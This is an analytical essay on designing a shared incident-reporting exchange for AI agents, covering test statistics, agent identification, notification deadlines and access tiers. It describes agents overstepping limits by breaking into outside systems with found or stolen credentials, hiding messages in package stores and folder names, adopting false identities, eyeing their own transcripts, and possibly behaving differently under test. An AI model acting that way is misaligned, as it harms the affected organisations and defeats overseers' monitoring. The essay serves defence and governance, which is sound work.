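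Investigating every layer can also show where an intervention would take the least effort. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented most of the activity with very little effort, but the comparison alone doesn't prove this, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks and OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning were more likely to find the board. To separate the effect of unsolvable tasks from the effect of longer runs, OpenAI would have to give agents the same long budgets on solvable tasks.

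The main drawback is the effort. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. If an exchange received 20 incidents a month and investigated each in the same way, the computing alone would cost $8 million a month. The investigation was also incomplete because the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI responded.

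Even with that budget, the three researchers could not read most of the material. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and it produced well over a thousand pages. They found that it made mistakes, in one case missing a large amount of data, and that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The model had also taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

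A subtler problem is that hindsight makes every ignored alert look like negligence. The responders on 27 June saw agents scanning a network during a test of hacking skills, which may not have looked alarming. In a good review, investigators would ask what information would have led a reasonable person to stop the run. Knowing that colleagues had seen agents using a message board a month earlier would probably have been enough.

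Most incidents will not justify this much work. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. An exchange could do the same, briefly checking each layer for ordinary reports and fully investigating a few each year.

### No patch and no signature

Once analysts know the causes, they have to turn that knowledge into something other companies can use. For a software vulnerability, this is usually a patch, and anyone who installs it can check the version number to confirm that the flaw is gone. Krell, who objects that an agent's behaviour can't be patched, sees a similar problem with detection. He told Infosecurity Magazine that agents' failures often have "no signature to match", meaning no fixed pattern that security software can recognise.

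Part of the Hugging Face case fit the usual procedure. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight catalogued vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The patches for these protect other Artifactory customers against human attackers as well as agents. A correction to an agent's behaviour is less reliable than a patch, because it usually makes a failure rarer rather than removing it.

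Krell has a point about signatures, because the behaviour changes form. The agents' first message board consisted of files in the package store. After OpenAI rebuilt the store, other agents put their messages in folder names instead. A detection rule written for the first board would have missed the second.

Inside someone else's network, though, the agents acted much like human intruders, collecting credentials and moving from machine to machine. Elastic, a security software company, has matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can switch on today. This is weak evidence that the rules would have stopped the attack, since Elastic matched them afterwards and has an interest in selling its product. Still, defenders already have some tools they can use. The objection is strongest for what agents do before they break in, when they are only exchanging notes or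 looking for a way around a task.

SAFE's proposed outputs are meant for failures of this kind. They include reusable tests, detection rules, reference configurations, incident-response guidance and policies that software can enforce. None based on a real incident has been published yet, but some are easy to imagine for this incident.

A reusable test could give agents an impossible task in a sealed environment, leave a message from an invented colleague in a place they aren't supposed to use, and count how many reply. A detection rule could raise an alarm whenever a package store contacts an address that doesn't host packages. A reference configuration could give every run its own copy of the store, which the agent can read but not change. The configuration is the most attractive of the three because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will try. But separate copies would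 have been less convenient, which is presumably why the agents shared a store.

These outputs can go out of date. If a test becomes public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and a later model may pass because the test was in its training data. The exchange would have to keep some versions private and replace them regularly. It would also have to state how much a pass proves, which depends on the number of runs.

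### How many clean runs are enough

In the UK institute's tests, agents acted without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If engineers changed the agent and then saw no failures in 20 runs, that would be encouraging. But even if the change had no effect, each run would still have a 91.8% chance of avoiding failure, and 20 runs in a row without a failure would happen 18% of the time (0.918²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

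The usual standard is to ask for enough clean runs that luck would produce them no more than 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate that the engineers want to rule out and n is the number of clean runs, they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

For p = 8.2%, n is about 35. Those 35 clean runs support only the claim that the rate is now below 8.2%, so it could still be 7%. Ruling out smaller rates takes many more runs.

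| Claim about the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 8.2% | About 35 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one run fails, engineers need 473 runs in total, rather than 299, to conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. They should also choose the number of runs in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it gets a long streak without failures will eventually get one.

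Even the figure of 35 is slightly too low, because it treats 8.2% as the exact failure rate before the correction. Another 122 runs could easily have produced 7 failures or 13. A comparison that allows for chance in both sets of runs (Fisher's exact test, one-sided) needs about 42 clean runs.

The method is impractical for rare failures. Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 runs, so it would need some 141,000 clean runs to show any improvement, which is as many as it reviewed in July. Testing the barrier directly would work better. If engineers tell an agent to try to escape in every run, 299 attempts that all fail would put the barrier's failure rate below 1% for attempts of that kind. This test doesn't measure how often an agent would try to escape without being told to, but that matters less if the barrier is good enough.

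All these numbers hold only if one run doesn't affect another. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of supposedly separate agents shared discoveries and joined the same attack. If 299 runs can communicate through a message board, they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The new runs must also resemble the old ones. Engineers who drop the impossible tasks from the test may see fewer failures even if the agent has not changed.

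Another assumption is that someone would notice every failure. If monitoring catches only half, 299 runs with no detected failures imply a true rate below about 2%, not 1%.

The hardest assumption to check is that the agent behaves the same way when engineers are testing it. The agents in ExploitGym spent days on what they thought the scorer would look for, and at least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. An agent that can tell a test from real work could pass 299 runs, or 299,000, and still misbehave afterwards. Engineers can make this less likely by disguising tests as ordinary tasks, but they also need to count failures in ordinary use after the correction. One company may see too few failures to draw any conclusion, so it would want to add the counts from every other company running the same agent.

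## Identifying the same agent across companies

Companies can add up their failure counts only if they know they are running the same agent. This is hard to establish because operators assemble agents from parts. An operator rents a model, writes instructions for it, puts a harness around it and starts thousands of copies. Two agents may share only some of these parts, and whether they count as the same depends on which part caused the failure.

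### Seven meanings of "the same agent"

The table gives seven levels of description for the invented agent that logged in to a supplier's server. Where the agent's failure would recur depends on which level caused it.

| Level | In the invented case | The failure would recur if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, version 4.2 | Training gave the model a habit of trying passwords it finds |
| Fine-tuned variant | A copy of Model A with extra training on billing software | The extra training created the habit or weakened a restraint |
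| System prompt | "Finish the repair without asking questions" | Other operators copy the wording |
| Harness | Harness B, version 1.8 | The harness lets every tool use the network |
| Running instance | The session of 2 March | Someone continues that session or loads its memory into another |
| Operator | The company that owns the invoice program | The company leaves passwords in its project folders |
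| Person it acts for | An engineer in the billing team | The engineer keeps giving agents the same risky task |

Identifying an agent at the wrong level can hide a failure. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, changing the system prompt and harness almost eliminated the agents' tendency to break into outside systems. So one company could run a model for months without trouble while another, running the same version with a bare harness, had frequent break-ins. If their reports named only the model, readers couldn't explain the difference.

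*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels at which incidents could be linked to an AI system: a single session, a user, one version of the system or all its versions. It also allows for narrower groups, such as every incident that involves both a hospital and the version of GPT-4 from 9 April 2024. A shared record would need this flexibility, because a company filing within four business days rarely knows which level matters.

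### An identifier for each session

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. They use "instance" to mean roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction.

The organisation that runs the system for users gives each instance an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the session, for example "model-a-4.2:7f31". When the agent contacts a website or other service, the identifier goes with the request. It can include links to information such as the system's safety documentation and a database of its past incidents. If the agent starts flooding a forum with spam, the forum can block the identifier and report it to that organisation, which finds the session and shuts it down. Without an identifier, the forum could still cancel the agent's access key or block its network address, but the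 agent could carry on at another site, where nobody would recognise it.

Under the proposal, a fine-tuned model gets a new system identifier that links to the original model's. A saved session keeps its identifier when the user reopens it, because its earlier incidents may help explain what it does next. If an agent starts other agents, their identifiers link back to its own. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent making scam calls creates helpers through several AI companies, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But users can easily break the links, for example by pasting an old conversation into a new session, which will then look unrelated.

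An impostor could alter an identifier on its way to the service, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration in transit, and a digital signature prevents forgery. To prevent a genuine identifier from being attached to a different agent, the issuer has to bind it cryptographically to what the original agent sent. None of these measures guarantees that the information attached to the identifier is correct. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety documentation.

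They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services. That caution seems right, since nobody has tried such a system at scale.

### Proof of who sent the agent

An identifier for a session doesn't prove that anyone gave the agent permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending two standards that already handle many web logins. OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to another, so that an online calendar can read flight bookings from an airline, for example. OpenID Connect adds information about who the person is.

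1. The engineer logs in to an identity provider, such as her company's login service, which signs a token with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, with an identifier and perhaps details of its model and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.
4. Before a service lets the agent in, it checks that the tokens are genuine and that the delegation covers the request.

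The delegation token ends when it expires. It can also give an address where services check whether the engineer has withdrawn it.

A supplier that required these tokens would know that a request came from an agent, whose agent it was, and whether the agent's permission covered the supplier's server. Delegation only protects systems that no longer accept older kinds of credential, so the tokens would not have helped in the invented case, where the server accepted an ordinary password.

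OAuth fits agents badly. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that permission passes in a single step from one program to one service. Agents act long after anyone gave consent, and they may call several services in one task. Operators who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent replay the user's token, which makes it look like the user, or give it a permanent key with broad access. A newer procedure avoids this impersonation by having the agent exchange the user's token for one issued on the user's behalf. But as of April 2026 no widely deployed type of token carried a chain of delegation that others could verify. If the engineer's agent hands part of the job to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third, the supplier can't reliably trace the third agent back to her.

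*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a token that records several levels of an agent's identity separately. The example token, for an email assistant, is valid for one day and has fields for the model, version, provider, session and the user who delegated the task. Analysts could copy most of these fields into an incident report. However, the example has no fields for the harness or the system prompt, which OpenAI's experiments suggest can matter more than the model.

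### Staff badges for software

The US standards institute NIST has started from the systems that companies use to manage their own staff and software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists existing standards that a demonstration project could adapt. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, rather like a staff badge. SCIM lets an administrator create, update and revoke accounts across many systems at once. The company would issue an agent's identity, its own systems would check it, and the administrator could cancel it in all of them when the agent misbehaved.

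NIST's post *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, or give them keys that remain valid for a long time. Such a key works for anyone who obtains it, so it doesn't prove who is using it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. An investigator could then tell the agent's actions from the user's.

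The benefit is mostly limited to the company itself. The name repair-agent-03 doesn't identify the agent to the supplier, and another company may have an account of the same name. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first effort, but the supplier would see the repair agent as one of these. NIST acknowledges in its post that consumer services are harder too, because they have little control over the identity of an agent that a customer sends.

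The concept paper also asked for advice on basic matters, such as which facts an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last longer than a single task, and how to revoke an agent's keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page from NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, summarises the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The underlying standards are mature, but NIST is still working out what to recommend for agents.

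### Signed web requests

Websites need a way to recognise agents from companies they have never dealt with. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their web requests. The proposal comes from employees of Google and Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites.

The agent's provider publishes a list of public keys at a web address. Its agents sign each request with a matching private key and include the address. The website fetches the list, checks the signature, and can then limit, allow or block all requests from agents that use that address. The identifier is the address rather than the key, so a provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation. To revoke a stolen key, the provider removes it from the list. A website with a saved copy of the list may accept the stolen key until it fetches the list again. Someone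 who intercepts a signed request can resend it without the key, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with one of the listed keys signed the message. Meunier and Major note that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The method also covers only web traffic, so an agent that logs in to a server by other means leaves no signature. The draft also lacks a way for website operators to share their opinions of an agent with each other, which a shared record could provide.

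| Method | Who issues the identifier | Who checks it | How it ends | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identifiers | The organisation that runs the system | Services the agent contacts | Services block it, or the issuer shuts down the session | Research proposal |
| Delegation tokens | The user, through an identity provider | Services that trust the provider | It expires, or the user withdraws it | Research proposal that extends existing standards |
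| Workload identities | The company that runs the agent | The company's own systems | An administrator cancels it | Existing standards; NIST is collecting comments on their use for agents |
| Signed web requests | The agent's provider | Any website | The provider removes the key | IETF working-group draft, which lapses in March 2027 unless renewed |

### Linking two reports

Suppose the repair agent's operator, which rents Model A directly from the developer, has reported the login of 2 March. A week later, a travel agency reports that its customer-service agent found a password in an old support ticket and used it to log in to a hotel chain's booking system. The agency bought the agent from a software company under the name Fernhill Desk. The software company runs it on Cloud Large, which is a cloud service's name for Model A, but nobody at the travel agency has heard of Model A.

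| Field | Repair agent | Travel agency's agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | None | Fernhill Desk | Misses the link |
| Model name known to the operator | Model A, version 4.2 | Cloud Large | Misses the link |
| Exact build of the model | A-4.2-0211 | A-4.2-0211, according to the cloud service | Links the reports correctly |
| Harness | B, version 1.8 | The software company's own | Shows a real difference |
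| Fingerprint of the system prompt | 5c0e | d871 | Shows a difference of unknown size |
| Session identifier | model-a-4.2:7f31 | cloud-large:02b9 | Misses the link |
| Network address | A gateway at the cloud service | The same gateway | Links the reports for the wrong reason |
| Behaviour | Used a password it found | Used a password it found | Suggests a link |

Only the build number reliably connects the two models, and the cloud service can supply it but the travel agency can't. According to Axios, the SAFE draft calls for developers, companies that deploy models, and cloud and tool providers to take part. The example is a good argument for including the providers, because they know which products run on which model.

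The shared network address would mislead analysts because it shows only that both companies send traffic through the same cloud service. Two unrelated agents could share it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that network addresses can help attribute incidents but may not reliably identify an instance.

Vague version names can also create false links. If one operator writes "Model A, latest" in March and another writes it in May, they may have used different models. Fingerprints of the system prompt can miss real links. If the harness inserts the date or a customer's name into every prompt, the same agent can produce different fingerprints. Operators should calculate the fingerprint from the template, before the harness fills it in.

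Even a correct link may be a coincidence. If Model A powers 30% of all agents, the travel agency's report had a 30% chance of involving it even if the model was not to blame. The match would be much more informative if the model powered only 1% of agents. Analysts need to know how widely companies use a model before they conclude anything from the number of reports about it.

They could then test the link. The exchange could leave a password in a practice folder and run Model A and a second model 100 times in each of the two harnesses. If Model A uses the password in 12 runs with one harness and 11 with the other, while the second model uses it only once with each, the failure depends on the model. If both models use it about 12 times in harness B and once in the other, the failure depends on the harness, and the travel agency's incident probably has a different cause.

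### Where identification fails

An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter, may have no build number. A fingerprint of the file identifies exact copies, but changing one of the file's billions of numbers changes the fingerprint completely, even though the model may behave just as before. People who run such models on their own computers have no company to issue session identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for issuing identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. The service might have to rely on users to report which model they were running. Analysts could compare the suspect model's answers with the original's on a few hundred prompts, although heavy retraining would make the resemblance harder to see.

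When several agents log in with the same credentials, the server's log contains only one account name, so an investigator may mistake them for one agent. OpenAI's agents kept stolen Hugging Face credentials in files on an outside service, where other agents could presumably reach them. NIST's post mentions a technique that ties an access token to a secret key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. The technique doesn't help if the agents can copy the key too, or if the agent that has it sends requests on the others' behalf.

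Agents can also adopt false identities, as they did in the UK institute's tests and on the German wiki. Signed requests make it difficult to pose as a known provider without stealing its key, but signing is voluntary, so an agent can send its requests unsigned. Operators could reduce this risk by routing all outgoing web traffic through a gateway that adds signatures and that the agent can't change. They could then block or flag any traffic sent by another route.

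A stolen identifier can do more damage than a missing one, because it can lead investigators to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that an innocent user may lack the resources or expertise to show that the system is at fault. They conclude that identifiers should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation. In the invented case, analysts would want to see the same login in both the operator's trace and the supplier's log.

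### The price of a new name

A reliable identifier is of little use if its owner can discard it after an incident. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its web address and set up another, and they don't try to prevent it. An operator could also change an agent's product name.

Economists studied the problem when online auctions and discussion groups were new. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large community in which people meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cooperates, that person loses 1 point and the other gets 2. If neither cooperates, both get nothing.

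When names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. Breaking the rule brings 1 extra point now. In the next round the offender has to accept being cheated and gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If α is the share of players who leave after each round, the offender is still there to be punished with probability 1 − α, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

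2(1 − α) ≥ 1, which means α ≤ ½.

When players can change names freely, an offender returns as a newcomer, other players cooperate, and the expected penalty falls to zero. Established members can restore the penalty by treating every new name badly at first. Changing names then hurts an offender about as much as the punishment it avoids, but honest newcomers are treated just as badly. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the two get 1 point in total instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no stable arrangement can sustain substantially more cooperation than this one.

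An agent with a new name might be restricted to read-only access, low spending limits or logins that a human must approve until the name has some history. Careful operators may want such limits for other reasons. But the limits would put a start-up with a well-behaved agent at a disadvantage against an established company with a mediocre one.

Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which makes new names expensive without mistreating newcomers but excludes people who can't afford it. The second is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate provider checks who each person is and gives them exactly one pseudonym for a particular community, such as a group of related forums. Other members can't connect the pseudonym with the person.

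SAFE might be able to track operators by giving each member one permanent number and attaching all its reports to that number, whatever the member calls its products. It would have to check who owns each member, or a company could get a new number by founding a subsidiary. Operators outside the scheme could still change names. Permanent numbers would not work for agents themselves, because an operator can copy software as often as it likes and no copy is clearly the original.

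The incentive to change names also depends on how other people use the history. An operator that would lose customers over a bad record gains much more from a new name than one in a confidential scheme that exists for learning.

### A register of agents or a record of incidents

Some of these difficulties would be smaller if operators had to register their agents before using them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that each agent inside an organisation have a unique, persistent identifier and a designated human owner with real accountability. A public register could extend this to agents that contact outsiders. A company that found an unfamiliar agent on its server could then look up the identifier and call the owner.

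Nothing this ambitious seems close to being ready. A related IETF draft describes a "Signature Agent Card", on which an agent's provider would publish its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The draft would also set up a registry, but of the fields a card can contain, not of agents.

A register would not have covered the agents in the main incidents of 2026. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing were supposed to stay off the internet, so neither company would have had much reason to register them for outside contact. With identifiers, Hugging Face could have seen at once whose agents had broken in.

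Scale is another difficulty. Uber alone runs 200,000 agent sessions a day, which would add 73 million entries a year to a register of sessions, and almost none would ever matter.

A record of incidents needs no advance registration and can include agents that no one expected to leave the laboratory. It can also preserve details, such as the harness version and the agent's permissions, that an owner might not keep up to date in a register. However, it gains entries only after something has gone wrong, and it can't show who owns an agent that nobody has identified.

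The two would work well together if the register were small. It could list models and the products built on them rather than individual agents, so that analysts could look up Fernhill Desk and find that it is built on Model A, version 4.2. Developers and cloud services already have this information, though some may regard it as a trade secret. The list would contain no personal data.

Permanent identifiers for individual agents raise serious privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues compare them to cookies, the small files advertisers use to track people across the web. If a personal assistant shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a political website, those sites could combine what they know about its user, even without knowing the user's name. A government could demand the database that links identifiers to accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use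 the identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

South and colleagues favour credentials with selective disclosure, which let an agent prove one fact, such as its permission to make a purchase, without revealing the rest. They also suggest separate credentials for separate parts of a person's life, so that a work assistant and a personal one don't share an identity. Chan and colleagues would attach information about the user only in high-stakes settings, and might let only public authorities see it.

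These measures protect users by making agents harder to link, which also makes it harder to connect incidents at different companies. But most of the levels in the first table have nothing to do with the user, so analysts can link failures of a model, prompt or harness without knowing whose agent it was. They need the user's identity mainly when they suspect that one person is behind several incidents, and the operator can keep that identity with the sealed evidence for those cases. The operator's permanent number is more sensitive, because anyone who can match it to a company can read that company's whole history of failures.

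## Who is notified and who may read the record

The published plans for SAFE are more precise about how soon people must be notified of an incident than about how much of the record they may read. A company that files reports under a permanent number will want to know who can read them.

### SAFE's timetable

Axios gives most of the draft's deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the one for customers.

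| Recipient | What the member provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | Notice of the incident | As soon as possible |
| Exposed customers | Notice of a "credible [data] exposure" | 72 hours |
| SAFE | First confidential report | Four business days |
| The public | Preliminary factual report | 30 days, where appropriate |
| Not specified in either account | Update on repairs | 90 days |

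The order makes sense because the people who can limit the damage hear first. In the invented case of the agent that logged in to a supplier's server, the supplier could cancel the password after one phone call, long before anyone knew why the agent had used it.

But the supplier has no fixed deadline. The 72-hour limit is for customers, and the supplier isn't the operator's customer. A slow operator can always claim that it notified the supplier "as soon as possible". The final text could keep that phrase and add 72 hours as an upper limit.

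It is also unclear who notifies the affected organisations. Axios reports that members do, while SiliconANGLE reports that the alliance does after analysing the report. The operator can usually act faster because it has the logs, but the exchange might reach organisations that the operator can't. When Anthropic published its three July incidents, it had managed to contact only two of the affected organisations. The operator should probably send the warning, and the exchange should check that it arrived.

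### When the clock starts

Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive reports when the hours and days start counting. They could start at the event, at its discovery, or when the company classifies it as a reportable incident. The word "credible" suggests that the 72 hours start only once somebody has evidence that data got out, rather than at the event itself. There is no similar hint for the other deadlines.

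The choice can change the verdict. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI broke no SAFE rule, because it had not joined and the draft did not exist in June, but the dates are useful for testing the timetable. The table below counts Monday to Friday as business days, ignores public holidays and uses an invented classification date.

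| Start of the clock | 72 hours end | Four business days end | 30 days end | 90 days end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, 18 June | 21 June | 24 June | 18 July | 16 September |
| Discovery, if on 1 August | 4 August | 6 August | 31 August | 30 October |
| Discovery, if on 31 August | 3 September | 4 September | 30 September | 29 November |
| Classification, if on 8 September | 11 September | 14 September | 8 October | 7 December |

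If the deadline runs from the event, OpenAI should have told the government in June, and the update on repairs was due six days after it actually did. If the deadline runs from discovery, which was in August, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days. Even 10 days is longer than 72 hours or four business days, although "as soon as possible" might allow it if OpenAI needed that time to work out what the agent had done. If the deadline runs from classification, and OpenAI classified the access as an incident on 8 September, it gave notice in two days, which looks very prompt.

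Counting the notification deadline from the date of the event would be unfair, because nobody can report what they haven't found. It would also penalise companies for searching old logs, which might discourage them from searching. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach within three days of identifying its incidents, but the earliest break-in dated from April, so under such a deadline its notice would have been about three months late.

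Starting the clock at classification is worse, because the operator controls the date. OpenAI knew about its agents' activity on the German wiki for weeks but regarded it as misalignment rather than a security incident, so the clock might never have started. An operator may also delay classification innocently. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, describes an escape by an Alibaba agent called ROME. A cloud firewall detected it, and the team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records.

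Discovery is the best of the three dates if the rules define it as the moment anyone working for the company had good reason to suspect unauthorised access. The team in Flores's example would then have had to warn any affected organisation before knowing that the intruder was their own agent. This rule still favours companies that never look for such access, but requiring all three dates in every report would at least expose slow detection and slow classification.

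### What each reader needs

Affected organisations need the most detail. The supplier has to know when the agent logged in, from which network address and with which account, and what it read, changed or left behind. But a single trace may contain several organisations' secrets, so the supplier should get only the entries about its own systems. The maker of a flawed tool should likewise get the details about its tool, even if no agent touched its systems. JFrog could not have patched its package store without technical details that would have been dangerous to share more widely.

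Other member companies mainly want to know whether their own agents could do the same thing. For that they need the configuration, the safeguard that failed and a way to test for it, but not the name of the company that filed the report. The full report could reveal an unreleased model or an important customer to competitors, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. A report is also more likely to leak when more members can read it. If each of 120 members independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 70% (1 − 0.99¹²⁰).

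Frontier Model Forum (2026), an issue brief from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. In information sharing, companies continuously exchange findings before anything has gone wrong, while incident reporting starts with a defined event. The brief warns that systems that confuse the two may be badly scoped and hard to enforce, and that sharing depends on trust and loses value when participants fear exposure. The distinction is sound, although the association's members have an obvious interest in limiting exposure. SAFE combines the two, and it could separate them by sending reports only to its analysts and only findings back to members.

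Independent researchers need access to some of the original evidence, because otherwise they can only repeat the exchange's conclusions. Outside researchers were able to revise the supposed motive for the Hugging Face attack only because they had read the agents' reasoning. To protect users' privacy, researchers could read traces on the exchange's machines and take away only results that its staff had checked for personal information.

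Governments need early warning of threats to public services, and they may see patterns across industries that the exchange can't. SAFE would admit them only as "non-controlling observers", which leaves open whether they could read confidential reports. Members would probably write more guardedly if a regulator were reading. A government with its own hacking programme might also be interested in techniques that no vendor has yet blocked. But when an agent gets into a government system, the government is an affected organisation and should get the same full notice as any company. Australia would have been in this position in the Medicare case.

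The public needs to know whether an incident exposed their data and whether companies are learning from their failures. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues in CircleID that the default should be "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. He reasons that people build AI wherever they have models and computing power, so outsiders who never hear the lessons will repeat the mistakes, and the scheme's members will eventually suffer too.

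Defenders need to know that OpenAI's agents passed messages through folder names so that they can look for such messages. The objection to publishing lessons like this is that attackers could also use them to design malicious agents, but a capable agent found this trick without reading about it. Working attack code for an unpatched flaw is different because it helps attackers immediately and most defenders can do little with it. The exchange could publish which safeguard failed at once and withhold the code until the vendor has a fix.

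Insurers may also ask for access. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident data. Insurers would want to see each company's history, but they could then charge more to the companies that report most honestly. Sharing only the incident rates for each type of agent would let insurers set a general price without penalizing honest reporting.

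### Five levels of access

These needs suggest a tiered design. The last column compares it with what the Linux Foundation, Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe.

| Level | Readers | Contents | What the published plans settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed evidence | The operator, and investigators with a stated reason | Full trace and users' identities | Members must preserve evidence. Who may open it is open |
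| Direct notice | Affected organisations, exposed customers, makers of flawed tools | Facts about the reader's own systems or data | Notice to affected organisations and customers. The contents are open |
| Confidential report | SAFE's analysts | Observations, inferences and the member's permanent number | Confidentiality and the deadline. Access for researchers and observers is open |
| Shared findings | Members and approved researchers | Causes, configurations and tests, without names | SAFE will analyse reports and recommend controls. Who sees the findings before publication is open |
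| Public record | Everyone | Preliminary accounts, lessons and totals | A report within 30 days where appropriate. Who judges this is open |

The most important gap is in the last row of the table. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Each of these can be a good reason to wait, but a company could stretch "legal" to cover any fear of a lawsuit. Accascina asks for whom publication is supposed to be safe, and warns against quietly treating embarrassment and commercial inconvenience as dangers to the public. He would let the company point out concrete risks without making it the sole judge. The exchange could also give every withheld report a review date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it secret for longer.

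### De-identification in a small group

In a small industry, a report may still identify the company after names are removed. Anonymizing reports is easier for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, on which SAFE is modelled. According to TinyFish, NASA removes identifying information before anyone else sees a report and returns the identity slip to the person who filed it. TinyFish says the system has received over a million reports without compromising a single identity.

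Accascina once filed such a report after flying through the corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Thousands of pilots could have made that mistake, so he would be hard to identify from the story without his name.

A report about agents that broke into a site hosting AI models during a hacking test of an unreleased model could concern only a handful of companies. Ordinary details can also identify a company when combined. If each yes-or-no detail is true of half the remaining candidates, seven details can single out one company among 120, because 2⁷ is 128. If each detail is true of only one candidate in ten, two details reduce the 120 to about one. Unfortunately, rare details such as an unusual tool or a new kind of test are often what make a report worth reading.

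Companies can also expose one another by denying an incident. Suppose an incident is known to have happened at one of four companies, and journalists ask all four about it. If three truthfully deny it, everyone can tell that it happened at the fourth. If none of them answers, the three that had no incident remain under suspicion.

Readers can also match an anonymised report with other publications. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion five days before OpenAI came forward, so anyone who received an anonymised report of the same attack that week would have recognised the victim. Axios describes SAFE's 30-day report as something members publish, presumably under their own names, so readers could match it with any anonymised analysis of the same event that the exchange issues later. The affected organisation will recognise the event in any case, because the operator had to notify it.

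Published entries should leave out the member's permanent number, so that a reader who links one entry to a company can't use the number to find the company's other reports. Each entry could have a random number instead.

A stricter safeguard is to publish a detail only if at least, say, five members could fit the description. The exchange could give the quarter instead of the date, or wait for several similar reports and describe them together. This would put SAFE's general principle of de-identification into practice. It would work well for invoice-processing agents, which many members run, but for an incident that only three laboratories could have had, it would suppress nearly everything except the advice. Engineers would read the advice to isolate their package stores but not the evidence that might persuade them to follow it. In such cases it would be more honest to ask the company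 to publish under its own name than to promise it anonymity that won't last.

### Correcting an entry

First reports will contain mistakes, because members have to file them within days. In the sample record of the supplier case, the operator inferred from its own log that the agent had copied only one file. If the supplier later recovers its record of opened files and finds that the agent copied three, somebody has to be able to correct the entry.

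The announcements and press reports don't describe a procedure for correcting or disputing an entry. The operator could correct its account in the update after 90 days, though that update concerns repairs. The supplier may dispute the damage, and the model's developer, which might not even belong to SAFE, may reply that the operator's own instructions caused the login. Neither can contest an entry it hasn't seen, so the exchange would have to send each of them the passages that concern it.

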